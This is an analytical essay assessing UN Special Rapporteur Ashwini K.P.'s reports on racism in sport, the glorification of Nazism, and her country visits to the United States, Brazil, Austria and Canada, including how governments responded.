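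She told the Council on 2 July that stereotypes still influence how athletes are "identified, trained, selected and perceived", UN News (2026) reported. She expressed concern that minorities and "caste-oppressed communities" were underrepresented.

Much of the report is about money. Children from poorer families may lack facilities, coaching, equipment or the fare to a match. Because elite sport recruits from youth leagues, a child who misses them may never catch up. She argues that these barriers are not racially neutral, since in many countries the poverty behind them goes back to colonialism. Palestinian athletes face more direct obstacles, as restrictions on movement and the destruction of sports facilities have made it nearly impossible for them to compete internationally.

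Her clearest figures, in Global Issues' *Racism significantly impacts access to sport* (2026), come from an earlier study of cricket in England and Wales. Black and Asian British players made up 8.1 per cent of male professionals in 2021, while people from ethnically diverse backgrounds made up 30 to 35 per cent of adults who played for recreation. The two figures cover slightly different groups, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain, but that difference could hardly explain all of it. The comparison cannot show where players drop out, or whether cost, scouting or prejudice matters most. She also found that white men hold a "very significant majority" of senior posts in European football.

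The most contentious part concerns the rules on who may compete. She calls the French football and basketball authorities' ban on head coverings in competition racially discriminatory in effect because it affects Muslim women. She also argues that World Athletics, which governs athletics, sets testosterone limits that disproportionately affect women from the global South, and that its rules on prosthetics may do the same to Black athletes.

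These arguments rest on the racial discrimination convention, but an unequal effect does not settle whether a rule is discriminatory. A federation can reply that the rule serves fair competition, and one would then have to ask whether a milder rule would be enough. Ashwini K.P. leaves room for that reply when she discusses eligibility rules in general, writing of "significant potential for discrimination" if federations ignore human rights law.

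JURIST's *UN rights expert warns racism and intolerance persist in sports* quotes her as writing that the convention applies "within all sporting domains". The convention binds states, not sports federations, but it requires states to end racial discrimination by private organisations. She therefore made recommendations to both. States should collect data by race and ethnicity, invest in facilities and coaching, and give victims a remedy. Governing bodies should identify what keeps people out and review their eligibility rules.

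Speakers challenged little of this in the debate. UN Web TV's *27th Meeting* (2026) shows that it lasted under three hours and also covered her visit to Austria and the report on Nazism. Qatar praised sport as a tool for equality, according to *Qatar Participates in Interactive Dialogue with Special Rapporteur* (2026), from its Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The Netherlands asked for examples of good cooperation between governments and federations in *RACISM*, a statement by its mission in Geneva. In *HRC62* (2026), the European Union thanked her for her attention to women and girls and asked about good practice in grassroots sport. It did not mention the French bans on head coverings, the issue on which France, an EU member, was most open to criticism.

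### The reports on the glorification of Nazism

The companion reports reveal little about her priorities because she does not choose their subject and has little freedom over their content. In *Combating glorification of Nazism, neo-Nazism and other practices* (2024), she explained that she summarises what governments tell her about their laws and policies without evaluating it. Including a submission does not mean she endorses it, and other UN bodies may have found that the laws it describes violate human rights.

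That warning matters because governments use the space as they please. Azerbaijan accused Armenia and Armenians of racist violence. Poland told her that hate crimes made up only about 0.17 per cent of the proceedings its police opened in 2022. Norway counted 1,090 hate crime reports in 2023, about 18 per cent more than the year before, and suggested that greater awareness and better policing might explain part of the rise. Ranking the two countries on these figures might favour the one that records fewer of its hate crimes.

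Her own contribution comes at the end of each report, where she sets out the law and makes recommendations. Her recommendations barely changed between 2023 and 2025. She called for better laws, national action plans, public education, more detailed data, and fuller use of the convention and the Durban Declaration. In both years she also expressed concern about the prominence of far-right parties.

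States object mainly to the politics around the subject. In July 2026 the Nordic and Baltic countries said that governments should not use "combating Nazism" as a pretext (Sweden Abroad, 2026). The European Union named Russia, which has tried to justify its invasion of Ukraine as a fight against neo-Nazism. The EU supported its position by quoting the previous Special Rapporteur, E. Tendayi Achiume, rather than Ashwini K.P., who had summarised Russia's submission in the 2024 report as neutrally as the others.

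## Country visits, public statements and the replies of governments

Between late 2023 and autumn 2026 Ashwini K.P. made official visits to the United States, Brazil, Austria and Canada, each on the government's invitation.

| Country | Dates | Final report | Presented to the Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 31 October–14 November 2023 | A/HRC/56/68/Add.1 | 8 July 2024 |
| Brazil | 5–16 August 2024 | A/HRC/59/62/Add.1 | 3 July 2025 |
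| Austria | Planned for late 2025 | A/HRC/62/55/Add.1 | 2 July 2026 |
| Canada | 28 September–9 October 2026 (as scheduled) | Still to come | – |

Ashwini starts collecting evidence months before she visits a country. For Canada, she set a deadline of 16 March 2026 for submissions, more than six months before the visit, according to The Advocates for Human Rights' *Canada* (2026). Both campaigners and public bodies write to her. The Ontario Human Rights Commission (2026), an arm's-length agency of the provincial government, prepared a submission to help her set priorities for the visit. She publishes preliminary findings when a visit ends and presents the full report some months later, when the government can reply.

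### The United States, 2023

Her first official visit was to the United States, where she went to Washington, Detroit, Los Angeles, New Orleans, Baton Rouge and Atlanta. She met federal, state and city officials, academics, activists and people who described experiencing racism. On the last day, she told UN News in *US ‘at a critical juncture’ in fight against racism* that it was too early for conclusions but that racism "very much persists". She admired how well Black and Latino activists had organised, and thought oppressed communities elsewhere could learn from their research and lobbying. According to the UN, she also raised the antisemitism and Islamophobia of the preceding weeks at her press conference that day. She had arrived less than a month after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October.

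The full report, *Visita a los Estados Unidos de América* (Ashwini, 2024), covers 19 subjects, from voting to gun violence, in about 13 pages, so most get only a few paragraphs. Some of its strongest evidence is testimony. Women serving life sentences without parole told Ashwini that prison officials had denied them medical help and told them they were there to die. Even one such case would be a serious abuse, whatever the national figures. Her own observations are harder to interpret. In the solitary confinement area of one Californian facility, she saw only people who appeared to belong to racial minorities. But most prisoners in California are Black or Latino, so a small unit filled at random might have looked the same.

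For national patterns she relies on other people's data. Black people make up about 13 per cent of the US population and 37 per cent of the homeless. The disparity is large, but the figures do not show how much of it comes from present discrimination, inherited poverty or the cost of housing in particular cities. The FBI recorded 11,634 hate crime incidents in 2022, including 1,122 against Jews and 158 against Muslims. She warns that the total is probably too low, because police forces report to the FBI voluntarily and many victims do not trust the police. The figures also predate the war in Gaza, so she relies on what communities and advocacy groups told her for evidence that hatred of Jews and Muslims rose after 7 October. She was also concerned that people who legitimately criticised Israel's treatment of Palestinians were being accused of antisemitism.

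In Louisiana she visited "Cancer Alley", a stretch of the Mississippi between Baton Rouge and New Orleans where petrochemical plants stand on or near former plantations. Most residents are Black, and some of their communities go back to people freed from slavery. She heard that an 18-month-old baby there had already nearly reached the recommended lifetime exposure limit for one toxic chemical. Her case that Black residents bear the pollution is strong. She also attributes cancer and other illnesses to it, which is plausible, but she could not measure how many cases the plants caused on a short visit.

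Her claims are better supported when she compares law with practice, or one law with another. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down the formula used to decide which places with a history of discrimination needed federal approval before changing their voting rules. She reports that states have since passed more than 100 laws that make voting harder, especially for minorities. Her main source is a submission from campaign groups, and the number of laws doesn't measure how many people were unable to vote. Her remedy is at least feasible, since Congress could write a new formula.

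In 2023 the US Supreme Court effectively ended the use of race in college admissions. The racial discrimination convention requires states to take special measures for disadvantaged racial groups "when the circumstances so warrant", and Ashwini argues that the United States may now be unable to meet its duty to guarantee equality in education. The government could reply that the convention leaves it some choice of measures and that it will spend more on poor schools instead. She reasonably answers that efforts to soften the effects of earlier bans in California and Michigan reportedly failed to prevent large falls in minority enrolment. She recommends that the government consider reinstating affirmative action in state and federal law, but does not discuss the fact that the ruling rests partly on the constitution, which ordinary legislation cannot override.

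She also wants colleges to stop relying on standardised tests, which she says unfairly disadvantage minorities. The evidence is more divided than she suggests. In February 2024, three months before her report came out, Dartmouth College brought back its test requirement after its researchers found that some poorer applicants were withholding scores that would have helped them.

There are also signs of haste. She dates the subprime mortgage crisis to 2014, several years too late, and describes Seattle's ban on caste discrimination, a city ordinance, as state legislation. She cites a 2023 communication to the US government to support the claim that courts disproportionately give Black and Latino defendants sentences that will keep them in prison until they die. That is weak support for a claim about sentencing nationwide.

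### Caste in the American report

Ashwini gave caste its own heading in her report on the United States. She wrote that South Asians there face caste discrimination at work, in education and in religious settings, and that some live in fear of others "outing" them as lower caste. She praised Seattle for banning caste discrimination and criticised California's governor for vetoing a similar state bill on the grounds that existing law already covered caste. She disagreed, arguing that a law should name each form of discrimination precisely.

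The governor's view is legally defensible, since a court could interpret "ancestry", which Californian law already protects, to include caste. But a victim would have to win that argument first, and an employer might never realise that the law applied, so her point about precision is a good one. Her claim that caste discrimination is "highly prevalent" in many parts of the country is less well supported. The survey she cites came from Equality Labs, an anti-caste advocacy group, and its respondents were volunteers.

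The passage also bears on India, which disputes that the convention covers caste. She presents this coverage as settled law in a report on another country, without mentioning the Indian government. She has written about conditions in India in her thematic work, for instance when she used Indian survey figures on Dalit women's access to health care.

### What became of the American recommendations

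Her chief recommendation was reparations for slavery, colonialism and the racism that followed. She suggested that Congress consider H.R. 40, a bill to set up a commission on reparations, and that the president consider an executive order. She also asked the United States to create an independent national human rights institution and to ratify the main human rights treaties it has not joined. When she presented the report on 8 July 2024 (ISHR, *HRC56*, 2024), the US government shared much of her outlook. She had commended President Biden's executive orders on racial equity, voting and artificial intelligence, although she regretted that the AI order did not explicitly address racial bias.

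President Trump revoked those orders on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, including the one on access to voting, which she had asked the government to strengthen urgently. His administration also closed the appointment system in CBP One, a border agency app that, according to people she met, sometimes failed to recognise the faces of darker-skinned asylum-seekers. It closed the system to end that route into the country rather than to fix the bias.

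Other UN bodies took up Ashwini's work. The Human Rights Council repeated her recommendation on reparations in a briefing document for its 2025 review of the United States. The US government did not attend the review that November.

### Brazil, 2024, and the question of land

Brazil's government already accepted much of Ashwini K.P.'s assessment. At the Council on 3 July 2025, she commended it for recognising racism as systemic, for creating ministries for racial equality and for Indigenous peoples, and for its quotas in universities and public employment. But she criticised the pace and funding of its efforts.

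She had travelled to Brasília, Salvador, São Luís, São Paulo, Florianópolis and Rio de Janeiro. JURIST's *UN expert calls for end to systemic racism in Brazil* (2024) describes meetings with federal and state authorities, racial and ethnic groups, service providers and academics. In her speech to the Council she gave 14 August as the last day of the visit, but she held her closing press conference in Rio on the 16th.

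In Brazil, Ashwini spoke of "endemic racialised violence and exclusion", UN News reported in *UN rights expert urges ‘bold action’ to end systemic racism in Brazil*. She cited police brutality and mass incarceration, and said there were "significant gaps" in how Brazil carried out its laws. Violence against women from racial and ethnic minorities was another main theme, according to Race and Equality's *Visit of the UN Rapporteur on Racism to Brazil* (2024).

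The government's reply a year later addressed one finding from that press conference, on the "timeframe thesis". *UN expert warns about restrictions on legal abortion* (2024), from the Brazilian human rights organisation Conectas, lists the thesis among the matters Ashwini connected with racial inequality. Under this legal doctrine, Indigenous peoples can claim only land that they occupied, or were already fighting for, on 5 October 1988, when Brazil's constitution took effect. Brazil's Supreme Court rejected the doctrine in September 2023, but Congress wrote it into law later that year.

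The doctrine illustrates her general argument that old injustices survive in present rules. A community that settlers drove off its land in the 1960s, and that could not go to court, would lose its claim because the expulsion had succeeded. Supporters reply that farmers who have held title for decades need certainty about what they own. That is a serious interest, but the state could protect it by compensating farmers when it returns land.

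In the final report she extended the finding to the Quilombolas, communities descended largely from people who escaped slavery, and in her speech she put the land rights of both groups first among the forms of systemic racism she had examined. Brazil's representative replied in the same debate. According to GICJ's summary, he confirmed that the government opposed the timeframe thesis, which was under constitutional review. He said Brazil had given final approval to 13 Indigenous territories, declared the boundaries of 11 more and resumed granting land titles to Quilombolas. The 2022 census had also counted Quilombolas as an ethnic group for the first time.

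GICJ dates the 13 approvals to 2023, though that is probably the total since President Lula returned to office that January. They are little evidence of her influence, since a territory takes years to pass through the process. Assessing her complaint about pace would also require knowing how many claims are still waiting. She and the government agreed on the thesis. The real opponent was Congress, which does not speak in Geneva, so a recommendation addressed to "Brazil" may have no effect even when the officials who receive it fully agree.

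In the rest of the reply, the representative accepted that structural and institutional racism persists and listed what the government was doing, including body cameras for police, new rules on the use of force, and pilot schemes in Rio de Janeiro and Bahia for the families of people harmed by state violence. A fall in the number of Black Brazilians killed by police would have been a better answer than a list of measures. GICJ's summary of the reply mentions neither abortion nor facial recognition, both of which Ashwini had raised in Rio.

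Some of the measures came before her visit. President Lula signed the revised quota law, which now covers Quilombola students, in November 2023. The federal decree on police use of force followed in December 2024, four months after she left. Brazilian campaigners had long demanded such rules, and the timing alone does not show that her visit led to the decree.

### Austria

Ashwini K.P. presented her findings on Austria on 2 July 2026, in the same debate as her report on sport. According to Riznic's summary, Austria has comprehensive laws and institutions against racial discrimination, but racism remains deeply embedded in its social institutions and public life and affects a wide range of minorities. She called for a broader response that takes account of people who face several kinds of discrimination. Member states generally welcomed the report.

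She had also found good laws and poor practice in Brazil, and would find them again in Canada. Her method favours that conclusion. Laws are easy to read and officials are happy to explain them, while the people who answer her calls for evidence are mostly those whom the laws have not protected, or their advocates. The conclusion may well be right in all three countries, and a visit is a good way to find out how a law fails. But countries can't be ranked on these findings, which don't show, for example, whether a Black person is more likely to suffer discrimination in Vienna or in Toronto.

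### Canada, 2026

The statement on Canada that attracted attention in October 2026 followed an official visit. In *‘Resurgence’ of racism and xenophobia in Canada’s policies*, an article for the left-leaning news site PressProgress, Johal (2026) calls the statement a report, but it contains preliminary findings, and the full report has yet to go to the Council.

Ashwini K.P. wrote of "multiple forms of systemic racism" and contrasted the protections in Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms with what members of minorities had told her about their lives. She said that racist narratives and hate speech on social media were helping to make hatred normal. Her wording was more careful than some of the coverage. She wrote that people she met "often described" harm linked to white supremacy and colonial legacies, and that white nationalist groups, racist rhetoric and polarisation "were described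 as drivers" of racial hatred. She was reporting testimony she evidently found credible, and had not measured whether hatred was growing or what was causing it.

Johal cites as support a recent referendum in Alberta, where more than a million people voted for proposals on immigration, some of which would limit immigrants' access to services such as health care. Amy Mack, who studies right-wing extremism at the University of Lethbridge, told her that the result provides numbers on attitudes to immigrants. It does, but a voter might support such a limit because of cost, or want the province to have more control over immigration for reasons unrelated to race. Mack also disputed that this kind of hostility is new. She sees a return to views common in Canada's early years, which fits Ashwini K.P.'s emphasis on colonial history better than an explanation based on social media does.

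Her most specific charge, reported on 23 October in Hindustan Times' *UN Special Rapporteur on racism accuses Canada of scapegoating foreign students* (2026), was that the country blamed foreign students for its economic problems. Canada has capped study permits since 2024, and ministers have cited pressure on housing and services. A cap is not scapegoating in itself, because a rapid rise in student numbers can push up rents in a college town. The charge is fairer if politicians blame the students for shortages that governments and colleges caused by admitting so many without building homes for them. To show that race is involved, her final report would also need evidence that Canadians blame these students more than other newcomers who add to demand, or that the rules fall more heavily on some nationalities.

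Canada can reply formally when Ashwini presents her report on the visit to the Human Rights Council. She presented each of her first three country reports in the July after the visit, so the Canadian government will probably reply in the summer of 2027.
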